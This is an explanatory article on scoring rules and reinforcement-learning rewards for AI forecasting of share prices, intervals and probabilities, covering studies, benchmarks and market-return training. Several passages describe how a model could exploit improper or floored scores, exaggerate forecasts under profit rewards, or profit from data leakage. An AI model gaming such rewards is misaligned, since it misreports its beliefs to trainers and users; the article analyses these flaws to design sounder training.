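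The factor of 20 makes these 90% intervals. Raising the upper end by one dollar adds a dollar of width, but cuts the penalty by 20 dollars if the price ends above the interval. These effects balance when the chance of the price ending above the interval is 1 in 20, so the best upper end leaves 5% of the probability above it, and the best lower end leaves 5% below it. The score is 20 times the sum of the pinball errors for the two ends. An 80% interval needs a factor of 10. *FinBench* (2026), a test of financial forecasting, scores 80% intervals for returns this way and calls the two faults it penalises "cowardice" and "recklessness".

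A single interval doesn't show whether the AI expects the price to end near the middle of the range or near either edge, and its expected score would be the same in each case. To get more detail, a trainer can ask for several intervals and add up their scores, which gives the *weighted interval score*, or ask for the whole distribution.

### The logarithmic score

The *logarithmic score* of a predictive distribution is the natural logarithm of its density at the realised value. It is strictly proper. The honest belief has a density of 0.020 per dollar at 100 and 0.0017 at 150, so it scores −3.9 if the share closes at 100 and −6.4 if it closes at 150. An overconfident distribution with the same median but a standard deviation of 0.06 puts 90% of its probability between roughly 90 and 110. It scores −2.7 at 100 and −25.9 at 150.

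The score has no lower or upper limit. If the AI gives zero density to the price that occurs, the score is minus infinity, and a single such rollout would ruin a training batch. High scores are unlimited because the AI can concentrate density on one value. A central bank usually sets its interest rate at a round figure, so a model forecasting that rate could put an extremely thin spike on 4.25% and earn an arbitrarily high score if that was the rate the bank set.

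Trainers therefore clip the logarithmic score, which changes what it rewards. Suppose the AI thinks an event has a 0.5% chance, and the program treats any probability below 1% as 1% when the event occurs. If the event occurs, the score is ln 0.01 = −4.6 whether the AI said 0.5% or 0%. If it doesn't, an answer of 0% earns 0 and an answer of 0.5% earns −0.005. Answering 0% therefore never scores worse and nearly always scores slightly better. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language-model agents to forecast events, notes that the logarithmic score is proper but its own floored version is not. When the forecast is a density, the same flaw rewards the AI for cutting off the tails and moving that probability to the centre. The distortion is small if the floor is very low, but it affects the forecasts of rare, extreme outcomes, which are often the reason for asking for a distribution.

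Limiting the distributions the AI may submit, instead of limiting the score, avoids the problem. If every distribution must give each price some minimum density, and the program scores exactly what the AI submitted, the AI cannot gain by misrepresenting its beliefs.

Metaculus uses a rule close to this for numeric questions. It adds 0.01 to the density everywhere and takes the logarithm of the density at the outcome. It also caps how dense a forecast can be at about 35, where a flat forecast, which spreads its probability evenly over the question's range, has a density of 1. If the outcome falls outside the range, the score depends only on the total probability the forecaster put beyond that end, as in a yes/no question. The site then rescales the result so that a flat forecast earns 0, the best possible forecast +183 and the worst −230.

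Suppose the share question had a range of 50 to 200 dollars. The honest belief would earn about 55 points if the share closed at 100 and lose about 66 if it closed at 150. The overconfident distribution would earn 115 points at 100 and lose 230 at 150. Metaculus describes the rule as proper, but it is very slightly improper if the forecaster chooses a distribution before the site adds its 0.01. The best report is then 1.01 times the believed density minus 0.01, so a forecaster who believes the density is 3 does best by reporting 3.02. That difference is too small for a forecaster to bother exploiting, though a model might learn to exploit it over a long training run.

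Metaculus averages the score over a question's whole life, which can also make the score improper. A question such as "Will the share reach 130 dollars before June?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes. If the average stopped at that point, a forecaster could gain by claiming near-certainty of a yes at the start and lowering the probability later. Metaculus therefore scores the remaining days as zero.

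### The continuous ranked probability score

The third common score, the *continuous ranked probability score* or CRPS, measures distance instead of density:

CRPS = (average distance from a random draw to the realised value) − ½ × (average distance between two random draws).

The draws come from the AI's predictive distribution. The CRPS is in dollars, and lower is better. If a forecast puts all its probability on one number, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error.

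The first term alone would teach the AI to put everything on the median, for the same reason that absolute error does. The second term gives some credit for spread, and the factor of one half sets that credit at the right level. In the running example, two random draws from the honest belief are 22.9 dollars apart on average. If the belief is correct, the outcome behaves like one more draw, so the expected CRPS is 22.9 minus half of 22.9, or about 11.5. Draws from the overconfident distribution lie closer to the outcome, at 16.9 dollars on average, but the second term subtracts only 3.4, so the expected penalty is higher, at 13.5. The expected penalty is 13.4 for a distribution twice as wide as the honest one, and 16.2 for a forecast of exactly 100 dollars with no spread.

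The CRPS can also be calculated by treating the forecast as a set of yes/no questions, each asking whether the share will close at or below a particular price. For a yes/no question, the *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Adding up the Brier scores for every possible price along the price axis gives the CRPS, so the CRPS is proper because the Brier score is.

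Unlike the logarithmic score, the CRPS takes account of near misses. Metaculus considered both kinds of score when it designed its own, and counts this as a benefit of scores that use the whole distribution. Suppose the share closes at 108. One model had put all its probability within a few cents of 107, and another within a few cents of 60. Both gave 108 a density of zero, so both get a logarithmic score of minus infinity, but their CRPS values are about 1 and 48 respectively.

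The table compares the three scores. Lower is better for the interval score and the CRPS, and higher is better for the logarithmic score.

| Share closes at | Interval cost, honest / overconfident | Logarithmic score, honest / overconfident | CRPS, honest / overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 / 20 | −3.9 / −2.7 | 4.7 / 1.4 |
| 150 | 287 / 820 | −6.4 / −25.9 | 37.0 / 46.4 |
| Average over the honest belief | 85 / 183 | −4.4 / −8.3 | 11.5 / 13.5 |

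All three scores favour honesty on average, but by very different margins. Overconfidence more than doubles the expected interval score but raises the expected CRPS by only 18%. The CRPS is therefore safer in training, since no single outcome can produce a penalty far out of proportion to the miss, but it also gives the AI a weaker incentive to widen a distribution that is too narrow. Properness determines which report is best but not how fast a model will learn to give it, so the choice between proper scores has to be tested empirically. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five of them by training a forecasting model under each.

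### Scoring a group of rollouts as one distribution

If a language model answers the same question many times, its answers form a distribution, so it doesn't have to write one out. Park and colleagues apply the CRPS to such a group of rollouts, each of which gives a single number. They score the group by its negative CRPS, and each rollout's reward is the group's score with that rollout minus the group's score without it.

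In their example of forecasts of 3, 4 and 8 for a true value of 5, the distances to the truth are 2, 1 and 3, with an average of 2. There are nine ways to pair the forecasts, including each one with itself, and the average distance over these pairs is 20/9, or 2.22. The group's score is therefore −2 + 1.11 = −0.89. Leaving out one forecast at a time gives the credits:

| Forecast | Squared-error reward | Group's score without it | Credit |
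|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | −1.00 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −1 | −1.25 | 0.36 |
| 8 | −9 | −1.25 | 0.36 |

The group reward gives the forecast of 8, the only one above the truth, the same credit as the forecast of 4. It gives the least credit to the forecast of 3, which adds little to what the 4 already covers. After the training algorithm subtracts the average credit, only the 3 becomes less likely.

The same arithmetic applies to the four rollouts that forecast the share price at 92, 98, 103 and 115 before it closed at 108. Their credits are −1.3, −0.7, +1.0 and +3.0, respectively. The forecast of 115 gets the most credit, although 103 was closer to the closing price.

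This reward beat squared error on all five of Park and colleagues' real datasets. With 12 rollouts per question, it cut the error for hydration free energy from 2.56 to 2.36. For the running time of small GPU programs, it raised the correlation between predicted and true rankings from 0.60 to 0.66. Giving a bonus for varied answers instead left the correlation at 0.59. The reward also raised the share of running-time questions where the group had forecasts on both sides of the truth, from 37.7% to 53.6%. This may explain the better averages, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

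The effect on stated uncertainty was larger. Under squared error, the model's answers on a program's peak memory use had a standard deviation of 0.002 bytes, so it gave nearly the same number every time, though its average error was almost 30,000 bytes. Across the five datasets, the coverage of its 90% intervals was off by 0.42 on average, against 0.15 for supervised training and 0.03 for the group reward. All three methods look somewhat better in these figures than they otherwise would, because Park and colleagues first rescaled each method's spread to fit its errors. Without that step, the group reward's standard deviation on the memory task was 303 bytes, also far too small. On running times, its distribution was so narrow that supervised training had a better CRPS, 0.307 against 0.339.

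Part of this narrowness may come from the formula. It pairs each forecast with itself, which adds zeros and shrinks the credit for spread by 1/*K* for a group of *K* rollouts, or 8% with 12 rollouts and 25% with 4. Counting only pairs of different rollouts would remove the shrinkage. Park and colleagues acknowledge that properness holds for the full distribution but not for a reward computed from a small group. The method also seems to need more than a few rollouts. The correlation on running times was 0.59 with 4 rollouts, no better than under squared error, and 0.65 with 8.

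The quantities in this experiment all had fixed values already. A molecule's solubility, for example, has one true value, so the ideal distribution is a spike on that value, and spread helps mainly while the model is still learning. For a future quantity such as a share price three months ahead, the ideal distribution stays wide however long the model trains, and the experiment doesn't test whether the reward would keep the model's distribution at the right width.

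### Probabilities for ranges of values

Another approach is to divide the possible values into ranges, or bins, and have the model give a probability for each. In *GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model reads a program for a graphics chip and gives probabilities to eight bins for how much faster the program will run than a reference version. Measuring the true speed requires compiling and running the program, so a good forecast saves time on the chip.

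They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, with three rewards. The first paid 1 if the model's most likely bin was correct and 0 otherwise. The other two added to that either 1 minus the Brier score or 1 minus the CRPS, with both scores scaled to run from 0 to 1. The Brier score is half the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities for the eight bins. If the true speed is in bin 4, putting all the probability on bin 5 or all of it on bin 8 gives a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. The CRPS is 0.14 for bin 5 and 0.57 for bin 8. The combined rewards are still proper with the hit-or-miss part included, because an honest report already gives its highest probability to the most likely bin.

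The table shows how each reward changed the model. "Speedup recovered" measures how close a search gets to the fastest program if it tests only the model's top-ranked candidates. "Calibration error" is the average gap between the model's confidence in its chosen bin and how often that bin is correct.

| | Speedup recovered | Calibration error | Error of the most likely bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.9% | 0.441 | 0.643 |
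| Correct bin only | −1.3 points | −0.031 | +0.118 |
| Correct bin + CRPS | −1.1 points | −0.025 | +0.100 |
| Correct bin + Brier | +2.1 points | −0.106 | +0.130 |

Khan and colleagues had expected the CRPS to do better than the Brier score, since it gives credit for being close. The 2-point gain in speedup is weak evidence, because the untrained model's result varied by almost 4 points between repeats, but the improvement in calibration is much larger than the variation between repeats. The CRPS may have done worse because its term was too small to matter beside the reward of 1 for the correct bin. The penalty for being certain of a neighbouring bin is a full point under the Brier score and only 0.14 under the CRPS. A trainer could test this explanation by giving the CRPS term more weight.

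Rewarding the model only for choosing the correct bin also weakened the link between its confidence and its accuracy. Before training, its errors mostly shrank as its confidence grew, but afterwards it was often confident about programs whose speed it got badly wrong. Adding the Brier score to the reward made the link stronger than it was before training. Even so, this model's calibration error after training was about 0.34, which is far too high to treat its stated confidence as a probability.

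### How well models set their own intervals

*QuantSightBench* tested how well language models state numerical uncertainty without special training for it. Qin and Andriushchenko wrote 1,000 questions from news articles, with answers that came out between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's shortfall in silver supply. Eleven models could search about 320,000 earlier articles and had to give a 90% interval for each answer. No model's intervals contained as many as 90% of the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%, and DeepSeek v3.2 came last with 61.5%.

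Coverage got worse as the answers got larger. For answers between 1 and 10, most models' intervals contained the correct value more than 80% of the time. For answers above 100,000, most models covered less than 65%, and several covered less than half. Explicitly asking for a 90% interval helped. Without that instruction, GPT-5.4 covered only 68%. The models widened their intervals on questions where their estimates were further off, but not by enough.

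Answers of such different sizes are hard to score together. A 1% miss on a city's population is tens of thousands of people, which would outweigh the errors on every question about percentages. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take the logarithm of the answer and of both ends of the interval before they compute the interval score, so that equal ratios receive the same penalty at any scale. Taking logarithms moved the best point forecast for the share under squared error from 102.0 dollars to 100, but it doesn't change the best interval. The price that the share has a 5% chance of ending below is the same whether the program works in dollars or in logarithms, so the score remains proper. Logarithms require positive numbers, so this method wouldn't work for a company's profit, which can be negative.

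They suggest using this score as a training reward. That would also make sense for the share if the AI had to forecast cheap and expensive shares together.

Newer models have since superseded all eleven. In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) published *ForecastBench-Sim*, which tested 24 models using simulated worlds. They saved a strategy game in the style of *Civilization* at turn 60, asked the models for forecasts, and replayed the game from there 1,000 times to get the true distribution of outcomes. The models' 90% intervals contained between 22% and 77% of the replayed values. The forecasts were particularly weak at the upper end. Outcomes should exceed a correct 75% point 25% of the time, but they exceeded the models' 75% point 56% of the time at 150 turns ahead. In forecasts of historical US measles cases, outcomes exceeded the 75% point 82% of the time at 20 weeks. These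 figures probably understate what the models can do, because Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning settings where they could and gave the models only a written summary of the game.

Widening a model's intervals may not be enough, because an interval can also miss by being in the wrong place, as Lee and colleagues caution about their own figures. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), a study of forecasts of experimental results, intervals meant to contain 80% of outcomes contained 46% to 54%. In a related set of forecasts, the average width rose from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points, but coverage rose only from 59% to 61%. The extra width apparently went to questions that didn't need it. A proper score would penalise that, whereas a rule that stretched every interval by the same factor could reach the right coverage and still leave the widths badly distributed.

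Training on outcomes seems to help. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, built a forecasting agent that learns from questions about the next day's news, and tested it with several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max. They scored numerical questions with a relative weighted interval score, where lower is better. With Qwen3.8-Max, their agent scored 0.74, while five other agents built on the same model scored between 0.87 and 0.93. With GPT-5.6 Sol the lead was smaller, 0.87 against 0.91 for the best alternative. One of the other GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored 4.15, although its accuracy on multiple-choice questions was nearly normal. A few badly misplaced intervals could produce a score that high, because the penalty for a miss has no upper limit.

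Part of the agent's advantage comes from how it searches and from written advice it collects from past forecasts. Chen and colleagues report that reinforcement learning alone improved a calibration score for numerical answers by 0.31 to 0.38, but changed accuracy on multiple-choice questions by only 1.3 points. The training seems to have improved the model's calibration more than its ability to predict what will happen.

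## Rewarding profit instead of closeness

A share already has a market price on the day of the forecast, so a program can also reward a forecast according to the profit that a trade based on it would have made. This can rank forecasts in the opposite order from ranking them by closeness. Suppose the share trades at 100 dollars and later closes at 100.50. A forecast of 99 misses by 1.50 dollars and a forecast of 120 misses by 19.50. But a trader who trusts the forecast of 99 sells the share short (borrows it, sells it and buys it back later) and loses 50 cents, while a trader who trusts the forecast of 120 buys the share and gains 50 cents.

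### What profit pays for

Profit depends on which side of the market price the forecast falls and on how much the trader bets. If the trader always trades one share, all forecasts on the same side of the market price earn the same, as under a direction-only reward. Unlike that reward, profit also depends on how far the price moves, so whether it is better to buy or sell depends on the belief's mean, not its median. Under the belief in the running example, the share is as likely to fall as to rise, but buying it earns 2.0 dollars on average because the gains are larger than the losses.

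If the bet grows with the forecast, exaggeration pays. Suppose the trader buys one share for every dollar by which the forecast *o* exceeds 100, or shorts one for every dollar below. The profit is (*o* − 100)(*F* − 100), so doubling the gap between forecast and market price doubles the average profit, and the best forecast is as high as the program allows. A trainer can prevent this by charging for size. With a charge of half the square of the number of shares, the reward becomes

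(*o* − 100)(*F* − 100) − ½(*o* − 100)² = ½[(*F* − 100)² − (*F* − *o*)²].

The right-hand side is half the amount by which the forecast's squared error is smaller than the market price's. Rewarding profit this way therefore rewards closeness again, and the best forecast is the mean, 102.0.

| Share closes at 100.50 | Forecast of 99 | Forecast of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | 1.50 | 19.50 |
| Profit from trading one share | −0.50 | +0.50 |
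| Profit from one share per dollar of gap | −0.50 | +10.00 |
| The same profit after the charge for size | −1.00 | −190.00 |

### The bettor whose wealth tracks the log score

When the forecast is a probability, rewarding profit can also reward accuracy without an artificial charge. In 1956 John Kelly studied a bettor who reinvests all winnings and wants the fastest long-run growth. Suppose one contract pays a dollar if the share closes above 100 on 2 June, another pays a dollar if it doesn't, and each costs 50 cents. The market's probability of a close above 100 is then 50%. An AI that has the same goal as Kelly's bettor and believes the probability is 60% puts 60% of its wealth into the first contract and 40% into the second. If the share closes above 100, the AI's wealth is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and otherwise by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

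The logarithm of 1.2 is ln 0.6 − ln 0.5, which is the AI's logarithmic score minus the market's. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) gives the general formula. If the AI gives outcome *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, the market gives it *q*ᵢ, and the true probability is *π*ᵢ, then log wealth grows on average by Σ *π*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ). Growth is highest when the AI reports the true probabilities. *KellyBench* (2026), a test of AI betting agents, points out that growth is positive when the AI's probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's.

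The logarithm is essential because a reward for average profit would favour exaggeration. Suppose the correct probability is 60% but the AI claims 90% and bets accordingly. Its average profit per bet rises from 4% to 16%. But each bet now multiplies its wealth by either 1.8 or 0.2, so over a long series its wealth shrinks by about 25% per bet, whereas honest betting would make it grow by 2%.

*Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) calls the assumptions behind Kelly's result "considerably unrealistic", though many bettors use modified versions of the method. The link to the log score breaks in several ways:

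- **Costs.** In an example from *Online Learning in Betting Markets* (2024), the two sides of a bet cost 60 and 70 cents, so together they cost more than the dollar they pay. A Kelly bettor bets nothing if its probability lies between 30% and 60%. Forecasts of 35% and 55% both earn zero, although their log scores differ.
- **Limits.** The Kelly stake on a contract with price *m* is (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of the bettor's wealth, according to *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012). At a price of 50 cents, a belief of 55% calls for a stake of 10%. If a rule caps stakes at 10%, a forecast of 95% earns no more than a forecast of 55%.
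- **Correlated bets.** Suppose the AI sees a 60% chance of a rise in each of five technology shares and stakes 20% of its wealth on each, which would be right for one bet alone. If all five fall together, it loses everything. Its log scores on the five questions would trail the market's by only 1.1 in total.

The formula also assumes that the bettor's trades don't move the price, and even a well-informed bettor can misjudge its advantage. *KellyBench* recounts that the professional gambler Bill Benter therefore staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount.

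### Two models trained on market returns

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Alpha-R1*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to help choose shares. The model never states a price. Each day it reads a summary of the market and the news and picks up to 10 of 40 "factors", which are formulas that turn a share's trading data into a signal. A fixed linear model ranks the shares by the chosen factors, and a simulated portfolio buys the top ten in equal amounts and holds them for five trading days. The basic reward is

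(portfolio return − index return) × 100,

so beating the index by 1.2 percentage points earns 1.2. A second language model looks for contradictions and invented facts in the reasoning, and its penalty can cancel a gain or double a loss. Invalid answers lose 5 points.

Jiang and colleagues fitted the linear model on data from 2020 to 2023, trained the language model on 2024 and tested it on 2025. After fees, the portfolio returned 47.9% on the S&P 500, where the index returned 19.3%, and 40.6% on China's CSI 300, where the index returned 22.2%. Without reinforcement learning, the same language model returned 12.9% and 15.4%, respectively.

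The test covered only one year. The training data also covered one year, which contained only about 50 separate five-day periods for each index. Jiang and colleagues also calculated a deflated Sharpe ratio, which estimates how likely it is that the performance reflects more than luck and the number of strategies tried. The ratios were between 0.39 and 0.85, below the usual standard of 0.95. They estimate that the S&P 500 strategy could handle only about 30 million dollars.

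Their portfolio's *beta*, which is how much it tends to move when the market moves by 1%, is also puzzling. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.24, but a portfolio that only buys large companies' shares would normally have a beta near 1. If the calculation compared the portfolio's and the market's returns over slightly different hours, it would understate the portfolio's exposure to the market and overstate the skill in choosing shares.

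Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic (2026), in *FinSMART*, trained a model of similar size to read a news article and label it positive, neutral or negative for the company's share. The reward depends on the label and on what the share did on the day the article appeared:

| Share's move that day | "Positive" | "Neutral" | "Negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose, and beat the index by more than 0.5 points | +2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
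| Neither large move | −1.0 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Fell, and trailed the index by more than 0.5 points | −1.5 | −1.0 | +2.0 |

This only loosely rewards profit, because beating the index by 0.6 points earns as much as beating it by 20. It also encourages the model to predict a rise or a fall. If a large rise and a large fall each have a 30% chance, "positive" earns −0.25 on average and "neutral" earns −0.56, so the model should guess a direction even when both are equally likely. Iacovides and colleagues made the rewards lopsided to stop the model from defaulting to "neutral".

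The training used same-day returns because next-day returns gave almost no signal. For one news source, the correlation between the untrained model's labels and the share's return relative to the index was 0.41 on the day of publication and 0.03 a day later. But an article may describe a price move that has already happened, so the training teaches the model to recognise news that accompanies price moves rather than to forecast them.

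The test did use next-day returns. From January 2019 to June 2021, a simulated portfolio bought the 35% of companies with the best news each day and shorted the 35% with the worst. It gained 264.9%, compared with 109.8% for the best competing method, and retraining every six months raised the gain to 406.2%. The return formulas include no trading costs. If the portfolio replaced all its positions every day at a cost of 0.10% per trade, it would pay 0.4% a day, or about 250 percentage points over the test. Some positions would carry over, so the true cost would be lower, but it could still cancel much of the gain.

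### Hidden risk and borrowed hindsight

Average return doesn't measure risk. When Jiang and colleagues cut their S&P 500 portfolio from ten shares to two or three, its return rose to as much as 176%. A reward for return alone would favour such concentrated portfolios. *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) recorded the daily stock recommendations of several chatbots and found them poorly diversified. One version of ChatGPT kept 18% to 20% of its portfolio in Nvidia, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks, research finds* (2026).

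Some systems can reward risk-adjusted returns, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe in *FinWorld*. Such a reward helps only with risks that show up during training. Suppose a strategy gains 1% a week but has a 1% chance each week of losing everything. It loses money on average, yet it has a 59% chance of going a year without a loss, and in such a year its measured volatility is zero.

*Leakage* occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model. *FinSMART* is built on Llama 3, which was released in 2024 and may have been trained on text about the events of the 2019–2021 test period. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured recall by having GPT-5.6 Luna guess, without being given any data, how shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for periods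 after the model's training data ended.

Leakage can also come from the test program. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good earnings news and shorted them after bad news. Matching headlines to prices by calendar date gave an average profit of 0.32% per trade. But many headlines came out after the market closed, so the rule was trading on news that hadn't been published yet. When Wang used the actual publication times, the rule lost 0.07% per trade. In training, a profit reward would reinforce any answer that exploited such a mistake. Koijen and Levy (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, likewise warn that optimisation makes the problem worse.

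### Does AI already beat the stock market?

Several companies said in 2026 that their AI forecasters were beating markets. The blogger Scott Alexander met one founder who claimed to have turned 35 dollars into 2 million on the prediction market Kalshi, and another who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a "market-neutral" portfolio. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) wrote that he believed them. The companies benefit from such claims because they sell forecasting tools. One of them, FutureSearch, gave Alexander access to its tool for the article.

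FutureSearch (2026) publishes its results, which are more modest. From August 2025 to 10 August 2026, its simulated portfolio of S&P 500 shares gained 27.5%, against 23.5% for the index, before commissions, borrowing costs and dividends. Its Sharpe ratio, which is return divided by volatility, was 1.45, slightly below the index's 1.51. The portfolio's long and short positions were equal in dollars, but its beta was 0.51, so it was not market-neutral.

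*Alpha* is a portfolio's return minus what its exposure to the market, and sometimes to styles such as growth shares, would have earned. In August, FutureSearch put its portfolio's alpha at 10.9% a year. Three months earlier, its article *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* had reported an alpha of 21% and a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 for the same portfolio. All the positions came from one set of forecasts, made on 5 August 2025, so the result is closer to one long bet than to a year of separate successes.

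The company's results on prediction markets were mixed. By 11 August, its simulated portfolios had gained 49.8% on Kalshi since February and lost 19.6% on Polymarket since April, while its real-money Kalshi account was up 5.9% after two months. Yet FutureSearch ranked second of 284 in Metaculus's summer tournament for forecasting bots, which scores forecasts on accuracy.

The best independent evidence in favour is Chen and Pu's *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026). Every trading day from April 2025 to January 2026, they had an AI search the web and rate each of about 1,000 large American companies. Because they collected the ratings before the market opened, leakage was impossible. The 20 top-rated shares gained about 50%, against 26% for the index, but the AI couldn't identify losers. The test covers only nine months, and the preliminary draft gives two values for the daily alpha, 0.184%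 in the text and 0.334% in a table.

Other independent tests found little or no skill:

- Wang ran six small and mid-size models 91 times over three market periods. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and exposure to the market and to styles accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average.
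- Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, had ten leading models trade Chinese shares with names and dates hidden. The best gained 85.3%, against 36.9% for the index, but only one model had a positive alpha from choosing shares, and it was just 0.2%, according to Klement (2026), in *AI cannot pick stocks*.
- Carlin and colleagues found no statistically significant abnormal returns in the chatbots' recommendations.

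These tests have limits too. Zhu and colleagues gave the models only price and volume data, so they couldn't show whether reading news helps, and stronger models have come out since. More importantly, none of the three studies tested models trained on profit. *From Knowing to Doing* and *Alpha-R1* share four authors, so some of the same researchers reported large gains from such training and almost no skill without it. The evidence that the training produces skill still comes from its developers' own backtests.

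### What each reward is good for

The argument for profit is that it measures information the market price doesn't already reflect. An AI that always repeats today's price will score well on closeness but give a trader no new information. Closeness can also improve without much new insight. Koijen and Levy asked models to predict how share prices would react to earnings announcements, then used the models' past errors to refine the instructions. One method cut the squared error by about 30% in training, mostly by removing a consistent bias, such as expecting share prices to rise on good results that investors had already priced in.

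The argument for closeness is that it gives a useful signal on almost every question. It can rank a group of rollouts whose forecasts all fall on the same side of the market price, while a one-share trade would earn them all the same profit. It also works for quantities that have no market price, and a proper score doesn't reward the AI for taking bigger risks.

A trainer can get much of the benefit of both approaches by training on a proper score and using the market as the benchmark in testing. Subtracting the market's score from the reward wouldn't affect training in groups of rollouts, because that score is the same for every rollout on a question and cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group average. In testing, the same subtraction shows whether the AI's forecasts improve on the market's.

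## From score to training signal: how the algorithm can distort a sound score

A proper score gives an honest forecast the highest reward on average, but a model trains through many small updates, each computed from a few rollouts and a single outcome. The way the algorithm turns scores into updates can change which forecast the model ends up giving, even when the score is sound. The main cause is that standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

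### From four scores to one update

The four rollouts from the first section forecast 92, 98, 103 and 115 dollars for a share that closed at 108. With minus the miss as the reward, their average reward is −9.5, and the standard deviation of the four rewards is 4.15. Standard GRPO subtracts the first number and divides by the second:

| Forecast | Reward | After subtracting the average | After dividing by the spread |
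|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | −16 | −6.5 | −1.57 |
| 98 | −10 | −0.5 | −0.12 |
| 103 | −5 | +4.5 | +1.08 |
| 115 | −7 | +2.5 | +0.60 |

The last column has a standard deviation of 1 for every question and outcome. Multiplying every reward by ten would not change the column.

### Why subtracting the average is harmless

If every rollout earned the same reward, the updates would cancel on average, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1 and can't all rise at once. Adding a constant to every reward, or subtracting one, therefore doesn't change the average update.

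Each rollout's own reward is part of the group's average, so the average isn't quite a constant. *AlphaBet* proves that this multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/*G* for a group of *G* rollouts, without changing its direction. With four rollouts, the update is three quarters of its full size, which a higher learning rate can make up for. Another algorithm, RLOO, avoids the shrinkage by comparing each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others. Under RLOO, the forecast of 92 would get −8.7 instead of −6.5.

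### Why dividing by the spread is not

Division can distort a sound score because the divisor depends on the outcome. For a single resolved question, division scales all the advantages by the same number. But if the share had closed at 150, the same four forecasts would have had a different spread of scores, and the algorithm would have used a different divisor.

In 2025, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, with the negative Brier score as the reward. After training with standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the share was 7.9%. Extreme forecasts can be reasonable, since many of these questions concern long shots, but in one case the model wrote "unless I'm missing something" and still gave a probability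 of 1.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) isolated the cause in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, using a toy model that only picks a probability between 1% and 99%. They gave it 10,000 yes/no questions from 20 categories, each with its own true frequency of "yes", and rewarded it with the logarithmic score. With division, the model learned to answer 99% for every category with a true frequency above one half and 1% for those below. Without division, it learned the true frequencies.

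They then trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether suppressing one gene in a cell would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. The outcomes came from laboratory experiments, and the test used genes that the model hadn't seen suppressed in training.

| | Calibration error, synthetic questions | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
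| GRPO with division | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

PPO, an older algorithm, subtracts the reward that a second model predicts. Accuracy hardly differs between the rows because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. A trainer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem, but the reward on validation questions started to fall early in the run with division.

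Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and three rollouts forecast 69%, 70% and 71%. Under the Brier score, the 71% forecast scores better than the 69% forecast by 0.012 if the event happens and worse by 0.028 if it doesn't. Since 70% of 0.012 equals 30% of 0.028, their expected scores are equal, and there is no average push in either direction. This balance makes the score proper, but dividing by the standard deviation of the three scores removes it. The 71% forecast then gets an advantage of about +1.2 if the event happens and −1.2 if it doesn't, and since the event happens 70% of the time, the forecast drifts upwards. The upward pull continues even when the forecasts reach 80% or 95%. The logarithmic score, or any other smooth proper score, gives the same result when the rollouts are close together.

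Bereket and Leskovec describe this as a feedback loop in which the penalty for overconfidence shrinks as the model becomes more overconfident. While the model's answers are scattered over the whole range, dividing by the spread of the rewards does little harm. Once the answers gather above 50%, the rewards spread out more when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty in the cases where it is needed.

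*AlphaBet* extends the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. In a large group, division in effect divides each outcome's probability by the spread of rewards under that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the right forecast is 50%, 30% and 20%, and the rewards spread out twice as much under the second and third outcomes as under the first. The model's best answer becomes 67%, 20% and 13%. With other spreads, the distortion can flatten the forecast or move probability between outcomes, so division doesn't always produce overconfidence.

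In *AlphaBet*'s experiments, training with division made the model's forecasts worse. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, to search dated news and forecast events from Polymarket, with and without division. They measured the forecasts with a Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The untrained model scored 0.731. With the Brier score as the reward, the trained model scored 0.763 with division and 0.673 without. With the logarithmic score as the reward, its Brier score was 0.779 with division and 0.687 without. The 0.779 is slightly worse than the 0.771 that comes from giving every outcome the same probability.

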